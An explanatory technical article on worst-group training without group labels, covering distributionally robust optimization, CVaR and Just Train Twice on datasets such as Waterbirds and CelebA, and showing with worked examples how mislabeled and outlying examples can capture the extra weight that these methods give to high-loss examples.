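# Outliers and mislabeled examples in worst-group training without group labels

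## Protecting the worst-off group when nobody knows the groups

Worst-group training is a branch of machine learning that deals with models that do well on average but badly on some part of the population they serve. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training data, and a small subpopulation has little effect on that average. Worst-group methods instead try to reduce the error on the worst-served subpopulation. Some of them need to know which subpopulation each training example belongs to, while label-free methods use class labels ("this photo shows a waterbird") but no group labels. Label-free methods give more weight to examples the model gets wrong, in the hope that these include members of a neglected minority. The examples the model gets wrong also tend to include mislabeled examples, whose recorded class is wrong, and outliers in general, meaning examples that do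 not come from the population the model is for.

### Groups and averages

A group is a subpopulation on which researchers measure accuracy separately, such as a demographic group or all photographs that combine one class with one kind of background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and it can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds and got 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The smallest group in their training set, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 images. A model could misclassify all 56 and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

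The birds also show a common cause of such gaps. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land behind them, so the background alone predicts the class most of the time. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the class that holds for most training examples but fails in the minority groups. Similarly, in a standard dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction" because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

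Some groups fare badly even when no shortcut of this kind is involved. For example, speech recognizers make more errors on minority accents. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat this as a typical result of optimizing for the average. They also worried that people whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them and the retrained model serves them worse. In their simulation, two groups started equal in size and accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary retraining almost nobody from one group was left.

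Often nobody can label every training example with its group, though that would be the obvious remedy. Online services may not ask users for sensitive information, and European data-protection law sets extra conditions on collecting it. It may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. Labeling can also be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that group labels for a dataset of online comments require someone to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

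### The four datasets

Much of the evidence on methods that don't use group labels comes from the same few public datasets, and the groups differ more from one dataset to another than readers might expect.

COMPAS is a table of criminal defendants, used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) used 5,049 training cases and defined four overlapping groups, two by race (White and Others) and two by sex (Male and Female). Their ordinarily trained model scored 69.3% on average and 68.8% on the worst group, so a worst-group method has very little gap to close on COMPAS.

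CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues combine hair color with gender to get four groups. The smallest, blond men, has 1,387 photographs, or 0.9% of the data. Zhai and colleagues instead combine hair color with each of eight attributes (male, female, young, old, attractive, not attractive, straight hair, wavy hair) to get sixteen overlapping groups. They included attractiveness because it is the most subjective label in the set and likely to reflect the labelers' biases. Papers that report worst-group results on CelebA may therefore be taking the minimum over different sets of groups.

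Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the bird dataset already described, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Its four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. Unlike the training set, the test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure performance on them.

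CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. It has 269,038 training comments. Each of its sixteen groups pairs one class, toxic or non-toxic, with one of eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The smallest group has 1,003 comments. Most comments mention no identity, so they belong to no group and count only towards the average.

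### Worst-group risk

Training uses losses rather than accuracies. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. The usual classification losses are large when the model gives the recorded class a very low probability. P is the distribution of the training data, Pₖ is the distribution within group k, and πₖ is that group's share of the data. The risk of group k is its expected loss, Rₖ(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)] with z drawn from Pₖ.

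Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples. When the groups do not overlap and together cover the data, that average equals the sum of πₖRₖ(θ) over the groups, so each group counts exactly in proportion to its size. The worst-group risk drops the proportions:

R_max(θ) = max over k of Rₖ(θ)

Group DRO uses group labels to minimize the worst-group loss directly, and it is the comparison for methods that lack the labels. A large network can fit its whole training set, which is a problem for both kinds of method because the loss is then near zero in every group and training has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO did no better than ERM in this case. It helped only when they kept the network from fitting all the training data. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on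 Waterbirds, against 6.7% for ERM stopped at the same point.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Without group labels nobody can compute R_max. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces it with something computable, the worst expected loss over every distribution Q that lies close enough to P:

R_DRO(θ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }

Here D is a divergence, which measures how far Q is from P, and the radius ρ is the largest divergence the method allows. In practice, Q is a reweighting of the training data. Let w(z) be the weight Q gives to example z divided by its weight under P, so that w is never negative and averages 1. DRO looks for the weights that maximize the current model's weighted loss, adjusts the model to lower that loss, and repeats.

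The simplest version caps the weights: w may not exceed 1/α, for some fraction α between 0 and 1. (In the formula above, D is then the logarithm of the largest weight and ρ is log(1/α).) The worst choice under the cap puts the full 1/α on the highest-loss examples until the budget runs out and zero on the rest. The result is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. It has a second, equivalent form, the dual, which is easier to optimize:

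CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ(θ; z) − η, 0)] }

The best η is the cut-off loss that a fraction α of the examples exceed. If seven of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other three have losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the plain average is 0.52. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst two, which is 2.0. The dual gives the same value. At η = 0.5 the two excesses are 1.0 and 2.0, their sum divided by ten is 0.3, and 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.0. In that training step, the two worst examples have five times their ordinary weight and the other eight have none.

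Hashimoto and colleagues instead limited the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. In the scaling of Zhai and colleagues, this is half the average of (w − 1)², and the radius that corresponds to a tail fraction α is ½(1/α − 1)². Like CVaR, χ²-DRO ignores every example whose loss is below a cut-off, but above it the weight keeps growing with the loss, whereas CVaR weights those examples equally. Hashimoto and colleagues tested χ²-DRO on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English, using survey answers from 1,000 crowdworkers to simulate how the user base would change. Compared with ERM, it raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of the minority who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse.

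### Why CVaR covers groups it has never seen

CVaR involves no groups, yet it bounds the risk of every group that is large enough. Suppose each group has a share of at least α. Then:

1. Give every member of group k the weight 1/πₖ and everybody else the weight 0. The weighted average loss is now exactly Rₖ(θ).
2. Because πₖ ≥ α, no weight exceeds 1/α, so this is one of the weightings over which CVaR takes its maximum.
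3. Hence Rₖ(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ) for every k, and R_max(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ).

For α up to one half, χ²-DRO at the matching radius is at least as large as CVaR, so it is also an upper bound on the worst-group risk, though a looser one. A low enough value of either guarantees low risk on the worst group, whichever group that is.

The bound can be loose, though. It is tight when everyone in the worst-off group suffers about the same loss and everyone outside it suffers less, because the worst fraction α is then the group itself. Hashimoto and colleagues describe how it fails when a group does well on average but has a tail of high-loss members about as numerous as the smallest group. DRO then gives extra weight to members of a well-served group. For the same reason, they called their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, admissions or criminality, where the minority that DRO implicitly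 picks out may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination. These methods were nonetheless later tested on COMPAS, a criminality dataset.

The values of α that work best in practice can also be too large for the theorem to cover the smallest group. The guarantee requires α to be no larger than that group's share of the data, which is 1.2% on Waterbirds, but Liu and colleagues got their best CVaR results there with α = 0.2. Zhai and colleagues likewise found that the best values on CelebA were many times the smallest group's share. At those settings, only experiments can show whether CVaR helps the smallest group.

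### Training twice

A second family of methods doesn't use worst-case optimization. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, first trains a model in the ordinary way, but too briefly for it to memorize the data. By then the model has typically learned the spurious correlation and little else, so it misclassifies many of the examples where the correlation fails. JTT collects all misclassified training examples into an error set, copies each one many times (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA), and trains a new model on the enlarged data. Unlike CVaR, which reselects the worst examples at every step, JTT chooses its error set only once.

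Liu and colleagues compared both approaches with ERM and Group DRO in 2021, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Both models are now several generations old. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| CVaR | no | 96.0 / 75.9 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 |
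| JTT | no | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

JTT achieved much of the gain in worst-group accuracy that group labels would have given. CVaR achieved little of it except on CelebA, where it lowered average accuracy by 13 points. The CivilComments column is a less reliable ranking of the methods, because simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic classes did about as well there as Group DRO.

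Methods that train without group labels can still rely on them for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for ERM, CVaR and JTT by worst-group accuracy on a group-labeled validation set, a smaller sample held out for tuning. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, which is below the tuned ERM model. Zhai and colleagues found that when they had no group labels for choosing among trained models on CelebA, ERM had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods they tried.

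### What a high loss is supposed to mean

DRO and JTT both treat a high loss, or a misclassification, as a sign that an example belongs to an underserved group. Neither method uses any other information about an example before raising its weight. This is reasonable on a clean dataset with one strong spurious correlation. But a correctly labeled waterbird on land and a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird can have the same high loss, and then both get the same extra weight.

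Classical robust statistics protects an estimate by rejecting the points that fit it worst, whereas DRO concentrates on those points. Hashimoto and colleagues recognized this conflict in 2018. They noted that a high-loss group created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, and that heavy noise substantially loosens the DRO bound. They left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues claimed that this was possible.

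## Four reasons an example can have a high loss

An example can have a high loss because the model has seen too few inputs like it, the recorded label is wrong, the input does not belong in the data, or the input does not determine the label. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded class, so a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6 whatever the reason. The four kinds of example differ in what the model learns when training gives them more weight.

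### What extra weight does to each kind

A minority example has a correct label and comes from a small group on which the model performs poorly. Giving the example more weight in training moves the model towards features that work for this group, so predictions also improve for other members, including people not in the training data.

A mislabeled example pushes the model towards the wrong answer on similar examples. Suppose a model cannot tell ten landbirds apart, and one of them is mislabeled as a waterbird. With equal weights, the best it can do is give all ten a 10% probability of being waterbirds, so it correctly classifies them all as landbirds. If the mislabeled one counts a hundred times, as misclassified examples do in JTT on Waterbirds, the best probability becomes 100/109, or 92%, and the model misclassifies all ten as waterbirds. A large network may avoid some of these errors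 by memorizing the mislabeled photograph separately.

Zhai and colleagues count wrong labels as one common source of outliers, but an input can also be an outlier in itself. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes pictures of voles and tayras among ImageNet's weasels and minks, although ImageNet has no class for either animal. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues discarded 166 CelebA images as unusable, including some with no visible face. Giving such an image extra weight doesn't help the model and can change its predictions on real faces.

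Whether an input is an outlier depends on the task. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a cleaned version of CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds. The cleaned version omits 119 images whose corrected species was not among CUB's classes. Those images are outliers when the task is to identify the species, but they still have a correct label when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

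An ambiguous example belongs in the data and has a defensible label, but the input does not determine that label. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain shade of hair blond. The best prediction is then a 70% probability of blond, and photographs labeled "not blond" have a loss of 1.2 however good the model is. If training counts those photographs three times, the best prediction falls to 44%, so the model answers "not blond" and agrees with annotators 30% of the time instead of 70%. *GradTail* (2022), which presents a weighting method for rare examples, also reports worse results when the method shifted weight to examples that pulled the model against its average update. The paper interprets that opposition as a sign of irreducible noise.

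D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, distinguish rare, correctly labeled examples, on which more data would reduce the error, from noisy ones, on which it would not. To test whether a network's confidence reflects this difference, they built versions of two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 60% typical examples, 20% atypical examples and 20% randomly shuffled labels. They then ranked the examples by the probability the network gave each label. Without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images), the atypical and mislabeled examples overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew during training until the ranking could not separate them. Augmentation separated the two groups, which is a first hint that signals other than the loss may help.

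### Hard cases

Annotation errors in text are often easy to spot. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, give an example from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The claim is that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968. The evidence gives the year as 1998, but the example is labeled "supports". The model correctly predicted "refutes". This mislabeled example does not come from a minority group, since supported claims without a negation word are the largest group in FEVER, with 99,303 of 178,059 training examples.

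Their example from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, is more awkward because anyone who counts minority examples by their recorded labels will include it. In the first sentence, Larry Gentilello says that no promising treatments exist. In the second, he says that effective treatments already exist, "not just treatments that hold promise". The recorded label is "entailment", and the model predicted "contradiction". Chen and colleagues define groups by class and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The pair belongs to the large group of contradictions with negation, but its wrong label puts it in the small group of entailments with negation.

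The same thing can happen whenever the class is part of the group's definition. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land that is mislabeled as a waterbird is counted in the smallest group, waterbirds on land.

Bird labels can also be wrong for a whole species at once. In Waterbirds, as Liu and colleagues describe it, species on a list of seabirds and waterfowl are labeled waterbirds, and all others are labeled landbirds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a new test set from the same bird photographs in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. Their class list marks the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as "water" and the green-tailed towhee as "land", although all four are landbirds under the Waterbirds rule.

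A model can learn an error like this, unlike random noise. Training on more photographs of eastern towhees marked "water" would lower the loss on the next one, so the error is reducible in D'souza and colleagues' sense, even though the label is wrong. If the test labels contain the same mistake, learning it raises the measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues' selection method adds to the problem. They kept 500 photographs for which a multimodal language model's answer differed from the recorded habitat, then edited the model to give the recorded one. A towhee that the model had correctly called a land bird would enter the set as a mistake to fix.

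It can be hard to tell whether a blond-hair label in CelebA is wrong or the image is ambiguous. Two annotators independently labeled 1,000 CelebA images for Wu and colleagues and disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them, compared with 23 for "male" and 377 for "attractive". Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and in 112 pairs only one copy was labeled "blond". A model that gives both copies the same prediction minimizes its total loss on them by predicting a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each. In some of these pairs one label may be wrong, and in others the hair may be between blond and brown. Wu and colleagues did not estimate an error rate for blond hair because they did so only for attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time.

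Annotators can agree with each other even when the dataset's own labels are wrong. The two annotators disagreed about "no beard" on only 34 of the 1,000 images, but 39% of 500 photographs that CelebA records as bearded showed no beard. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) counts "no beard" as a subjective attribute for this reason. By the definitions used here, most of that 39% are mislabeled, because two people who looked carefully could settle the answer.

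A harder case is a minority example that is mislabeled because annotators misjudge the group. For example, annotators who don't know a dialect might mark harmless comments in it as toxic. Giving such a comment extra weight teaches the model the annotators' mistake about the group. If the same annotators labeled the test set, worst-group accuracy may go up while the model gets worse for the group. The comment therefore counts as mislabeled, even though it comes from an underserved group. Label noise concentrated in minority groups is a particular problem for any method that relies on losses.

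Wildlife photographs are a real but less troubling example of annotators not knowing the group. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet are mislabeled, partly because the annotators were inexperienced. In the class for the kit fox, a particular species, 92% of the images show young foxes of other species. A model trained on that class may well have its highest losses on the few real kit foxes, which are labeled correctly.

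### The only example of its kind

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers a correctly labeled example that is the only one of its kind in the training data. It treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations whose frequencies the learner does not know. If the training set has n examples and a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, the learner can expect to see about one example from it. Learning that example's label then improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If the subpopulation is far rarer than 1/n, learning the label barely improves accuracy. Feldman calls the first kind of example "atypical" and the second an "outlier", and his central point is that the learner cannot tell the two apart from a single sample.

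The learner can still work out what such an example is worth on average. Let a be the frequency of a subpopulation, drawn from a known spread of frequencies. Given that the subpopulation appeared exactly once, its expected frequency is

τ₁ = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman proves that a learner's expected error rises by at least τ₁ for each one-off example (the only one from its subpopulation) that it fails to fit. For n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.09/n. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

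This reasoning also applies to some wrong labels. If nothing else in the data shows what an example's label should be, and the recorded label is more likely than any other, the learner should fit it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The mislabeled landbird among ten lookalikes is different because the other nine show that its label is wrong. Feldman notes that memorizing such a label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

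In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, he found that the examples image models memorize include both mislabeled or outlying images and correctly labeled but atypical ones. Removing the memorized examples from the training set lowered accuracy significantly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of what it has memorized.

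Feldman's theorem is a reason to keep a lone example, but it doesn't justify giving that example a weight of 100, because the theorem is about average error and about whether to fit an example at all. Raising the weight also assumes that the example's subpopulation matters and its label is right. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorizing wrong patterns may hurt when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

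### The argument for weighting by loss

The case for label-free methods rests on three premises:

1. Minority examples have a high loss.
2. High-loss examples are mostly minority examples.
3. Giving those examples more weight improves the model for the minority.

The first is close to true by definition, since a minority example comes from a group on which the model performs poorly. Most of the dispute about noise is over the second, which does not follow from the first. Even if nearly every minority example had a high loss, most high-loss examples could still come from a much larger majority. JTT's gains on the standard benchmarks support the third, although the misjudged dialect shows how it can fail.

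Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labeled examples, 50 of them from a minority group. A model misclassifies 30 of the 50 minority examples and 20 of the other 950, so 60% of its errors are minority examples. If 5% of all the labels are then flipped at random and the model stays the same, about 47 majority examples that it classified correctly now count as errors. Correctly labeled minority examples drop to about 30% of the errors, although the model's accuracy on the minority's true labels hasn't changed.

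### How often a high loss means a minority example

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) offer the most direct evidence for the second premise in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, ran it on held-out data from Waterbirds and CelebA, and ranked the examples in each class by loss. Minority examples made up a growing share of the selection as they narrowed it to the highest losses, and most of the examples with the lowest losses came from the majority. They note that the pattern is different on MultiNLI.

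A rising share is a weaker finding than a majority share, as the paper's own numbers show. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the model's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. A score above zero means the model predicts blond hair. Blond women average 6.42 with a standard deviation of 6.48, and blond men average −1.02 with a standard deviation of 7.64. If the scores follow a bell curve within each group, as the paper's theory assumes, the model classifies about 45% of blond men correctly, close to the 47.4% that Ghaznavi and colleagues measured. But only 6% of the people with blond hair are men, so on the same assumption men make up about 18% of the blond photographs that the model misclassifies. They outnumber women only in about the 1% of blond photographs with the highest loss.

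The held-out data in Waterbirds are balanced between land and water backgrounds, which makes the premise that errors are mostly minority examples look stronger than it is for the training data. By the same calculation, minority examples make up about 98% of the errors in one of the two bird classes in the balanced data, but only about 70% at the training data's 95:5 split.

Still, the signal was strong enough to be useful. Ghaznavi and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss held-out examples from each class. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 88.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.4% to 85.3% on CelebA. Their theory models each class as a mixture of a minority and a majority, with no component for mislabeled examples.

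The evidence therefore assumes that wrong labels are rare compared with the minority, a much stricter condition than being rare in the whole dataset. Waterbirds has roughly 3,500 training images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. If annotators had recorded 1.6% of those landbirds as waterbirds, half of the recorded group "waterbirds on land" would be mislabeled. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* puts the error rate of CUB's species labels at about 4%, though many of those errors are presumably between two landbird species or two waterbird species, which doesn't change the class in Waterbirds.

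The mislabeled birds would also have the highest losses. In the logits of Ghaznavi and colleagues, majority examples of one bird class average −19.17, so flipping the label of a typical one gives it a loss of about 19. The flip also moves its recorded group to the minority of the other class, whose genuine members average 2.55, on the correct side of zero. Anyone counting high-loss examples by recorded group would therefore mistake these birds for more evidence that high-loss examples are minority examples.

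The minority share rose in CelebA even though some of its labels are wrong, but it is uncertain how much of the rise comes from men who are really blond. Among the duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues checked, 7% of the photographs labeled "blond" had a copy without that label, so doubtful labels may be about as common in the blond class as men are. Any dark-haired man mislabeled as blond counts as a minority example, and his photograph is likely to have a very high loss.

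## Why DRO puts its weight on noisy examples

A photograph of a dark-haired man mislabeled as blond has little effect on an ordinarily trained model, because it is one of 162,770 photographs. Under DRO, its effect depends on its loss. Every version of DRO gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, but the formulas differ, and in some the weight rises much more steeply with loss than in others.

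### From losses to weights

DRO first finds the weights w that maximize the weighted loss. It then updates the model as in ordinary training, but multiplies each example's gradient (how the loss on that example changes with the model's parameters) by the example's weight. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to small random batches of data, which makes DRO practical on large datasets.

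For CVaR, which only caps the weights, the formula is:

w = 1/α if ℓ > η, and w = 0 if ℓ < η

Here η is the cut-off loss from the dual formula. If both losses exceed η, an example with a loss of 30 gets no more weight than one with a loss of 3.

χ²-DRO limits the average of ½(w − 1)², so each further increase in a weight uses up more of the allowance than the last. With a multiplier λ for that limit and a multiplier μ for the condition that the weights average 1, the best weight for an example satisfies ℓ − λ(w − 1) − μ = 0. Solving for w gives (ℓ − η)/λ, where η = μ − λ. Weights can't be negative, so examples below η get zero, and the averaging condition fixes λ:

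w = max(ℓ − η, 0) / E[max(ℓ − η, 0)]

Each example's weight is therefore proportional to how far its loss exceeds the threshold. A larger radius ρ raises the threshold and concentrates the weight on fewer examples.

A third version limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of w·log w. The same calculation gives

w = exp(ℓ/γ) / E[exp(ℓ/γ)]

where γ shrinks as the radius grows. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, derive this formula for weights on groups, and it becomes the formula above when every example is its own group. No example gets zero weight, but each increase of γ in the loss multiplies the weight by 2.7.

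### A dataset of 1,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 920 majority examples with a loss of 0.1 each, 50 minority examples with a loss of 1.0, and 30 mislabeled examples with a loss of 3.0. The minority is 5% of the data, so α = 0.05 is the natural setting for CVaR.

The worst 5% is 50 examples, which include all 30 mislabeled examples and only 20 from the minority. Each of the 50 has a weight of 20, so the mislabeled examples get 60% of the weight although they are 3% of the data. The objective is the average loss over the 50 examples, (30 × 3.0 + 20 × 1.0)/50 = 2.2.

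The table compares this with the other methods. Each has the tightest limit that would still let it put all its weight on the 50 minority examples: a cap of 20 for CVaR, a radius of 9.5 for χ²-DRO, and a radius of log 20, or about 3.0, for KL-DRO.

| Method | Weight on majority | Weight on minority | Weight on mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| CVaR | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| χ²-DRO | 0% | 25% | 75% |
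| KL-DRO | 5.5% | 2.1% | 92.4% |

For χ²-DRO, the threshold is η = 0.5, so a mislabeled example gets a weight of 25 and a minority example a weight of 5. Zhai and colleagues match a much larger radius, 180.5, to α = 0.05, and at that radius all the weight goes to the mislabeled examples.

CVaR gives the minority more weight than ERM does, but it increases the weight on wrong labels even more. Halving the minority's loss lowers the ERM objective by 0.025 and the CVaR objective by 0.2, eight times as much. Halving the loss on the wrong labels lowers the ERM objective by 0.045 and the CVaR objective by 0.9, twenty times as much. Most of the reduction in the CVaR objective during training can therefore come from learning the wrong labels.

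The theoretical guarantee still holds in this example because the minority's risk of 1.0 is below the CVaR of 2.2. But the wrong labels loosen the bound, so a model can lower it a long way without reducing the minority's risk.

Raising α from 0.03 to 0.1 would cut the mislabeled examples' share of the weight from 100% to 30%, because the worst 100 examples include all 50 from the minority and 20 from the majority as well as the 30 mislabeled ones. This may be one reason why the best values of α in practice are much larger than the smallest group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, an α that matched the smallest group would be 1.2%. If 1.2% of the examples were mislabeled and had the highest losses, they would take all the weight.

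Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, trace the trouble to confusing contamination of the data before training with a shift in the population after training. DRO covers distributions close to the training data because the population may shift, but if the training data are contaminated, those distributions are close to the wrong one. They warn that CVaR and related objectives can amplify the outliers, and they instead measure distance by how far data points would have to move. The problem also arises in newer uses of DRO, such as training one model from several teachers. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines DRO with robust statistics for this task because outliers tend to dominate the worst case.

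### What changes during training

The weights above are for a single step. If the minority is learnable, its loss falls as training continues, and its weight usually falls too. Suppose its loss drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and nothing else changes. Under χ²-DRO with the same radius, the minority's share of the weight falls from 25% to 18%, while the mislabeled share rises slightly, to 76%. Under CVaR, the minority's share stays at 40% and the mislabeled share at 60% until the minority's loss falls to the majority's. After that, the mislabeled examples still get 60%, and the other 40% can fall on any of the 970 correctly labeled examples.

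The loss on a mislabeled example can rise as the model improves. If a landbird is mislabeled as a waterbird, a model that gets better at recognizing landbirds will assign a lower probability to the waterbird label. When that probability falls from 5% to 1%, the loss rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

Suppose the ten lookalike landbirds, one of them mislabeled as a waterbird, are the whole training set. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average loss of the two examples with the highest loss. At ERM's prediction, a 10% probability of waterbird, those two are the mislabeled bird and one of the others. Their average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 50%. In general, if a share p of identical-looking examples has the wrong label, CVaR raises the predicted probability of the wrong class from p to p/α, up to a limit of one half. Beyond one half, the correctly labeled examples have the higher loss, and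 the weight moves to them.

JTT, which sets its weights once, raised the predicted probability that the same ten landbirds were waterbirds well above 50%. With CVaR, the probability stops at 50% because the weights are recomputed at every step. At that point, a tiny update can change the model's prediction for all ten birds, which could make accuracy jump around even while the training loss falls smoothly.

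A large network can also reduce its loss on the mislabeled bird to almost zero by memorizing the wrong label.

Early stopping, which Group DRO needed even on clean data, can keep a network from memorizing its wrong labels. But the loss on those examples then stays high, so label-free DRO keeps giving them weight until training ends. A worst-group method is therefore most exposed to noise under the same setting that lets it work on clean data.

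### The precedent in boosting

Boosting had this problem long before DRO became popular in machine learning. A boosting algorithm builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones, adding them one at a time and each time giving more weight to the examples that the current vote gets wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version, weights an example by e^(−m), where m is the example's margin, the score of the vote in favor of the recorded class. The margin is negative when the vote favors a different class.

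The logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)). With γ held at 1, KL-DRO minimizes the average of exp(ℓ) = 1 + e^(−m), which is AdaBoost's objective plus a constant. For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that minimizing CVaR error over combinations of models is equivalent to maximizing the objective of a variant of LPBoost, a boosting algorithm that caps the weight on each example.

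Researchers noticed as early as 1996 that AdaBoost could do badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its exponential weights overemphasize noisy examples, and several later algorithms used gentler weights. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) showed that gentler weights are not enough for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss.

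Their counterexample has only four data points, all of them positive: one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ). In this construction γ is a small positive number, unrelated to the γ of KL-DRO. The rule "positive if the first coordinate is above zero" classifies all four correctly, and the booster can learn that rule from clean data. Now let each label flip at random with some fixed probability below one half:

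1. The rule is very confident about the point at (1, 0), so flipped copies of that point have a very high loss.
2. The booster can reduce this loss by relying less on the first coordinate and more on the second.
3. The point at (γ, 5γ) favors a positive weight on the second coordinate, and it outweighs the two points at (γ, −γ), which favor a negative one.
4. The booster ends up with so much weight on the second coordinate that it misclassifies both points at (γ, −γ), half of the dataset.

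For any noise rate above zero, some value of γ makes this happen. Stopping early doesn't prevent it, and even with a limit on the total size of the voting weights, a similar dataset brings the error arbitrarily close to one half. The two misclassified points had correct labels in the clean data, but classifying them correctly would have raised the loss too much on other points. A minority can be misclassified under DRO for the same reason.

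However, the result depends on the model being linear. Long and Servedio explain that a linear model has to trade many low-loss errors against a few high-loss ones, whereas an unrestricted model could give every error the same low loss by being less confident. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, confirm this with a boosting algorithm that can build decision trees and other flexible models. On the same four points, it learns the best possible classifier at any noise rate, but it fails like the others when restricted to linear models. Their analysis assumes that the learner trains on every possible input, so it doesn't show how such models do on new data. Long and Servedio's result is therefore a warning for DRO on linear models or on the last layer of a network, but it doesn't prove that a whole network will fail.

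### Does DRO change the classifier at all?

Hu and colleagues proved that in important cases DRO produces the classifier that is best for the training distribution, just as ERM does. This is a more basic objection, because DRO is meant to produce a classifier that performs well when the population shifts.

Their first theorem concerns the error rate, which counts each example as right or wrong. Under this loss, any reweighting that favors high-loss examples favors the misclassified ones. *Boosted CVaR Classification* shows that the CVaR of the error is the ordinary error rate divided by α, capped at 1. At α = 0.05, models with error rates of 3% and 4% have CVaR errors of 60% and 80%. CVaR error therefore ranks models the same way as average error, so tuning by it cannot pick out a model that is better for a minority.

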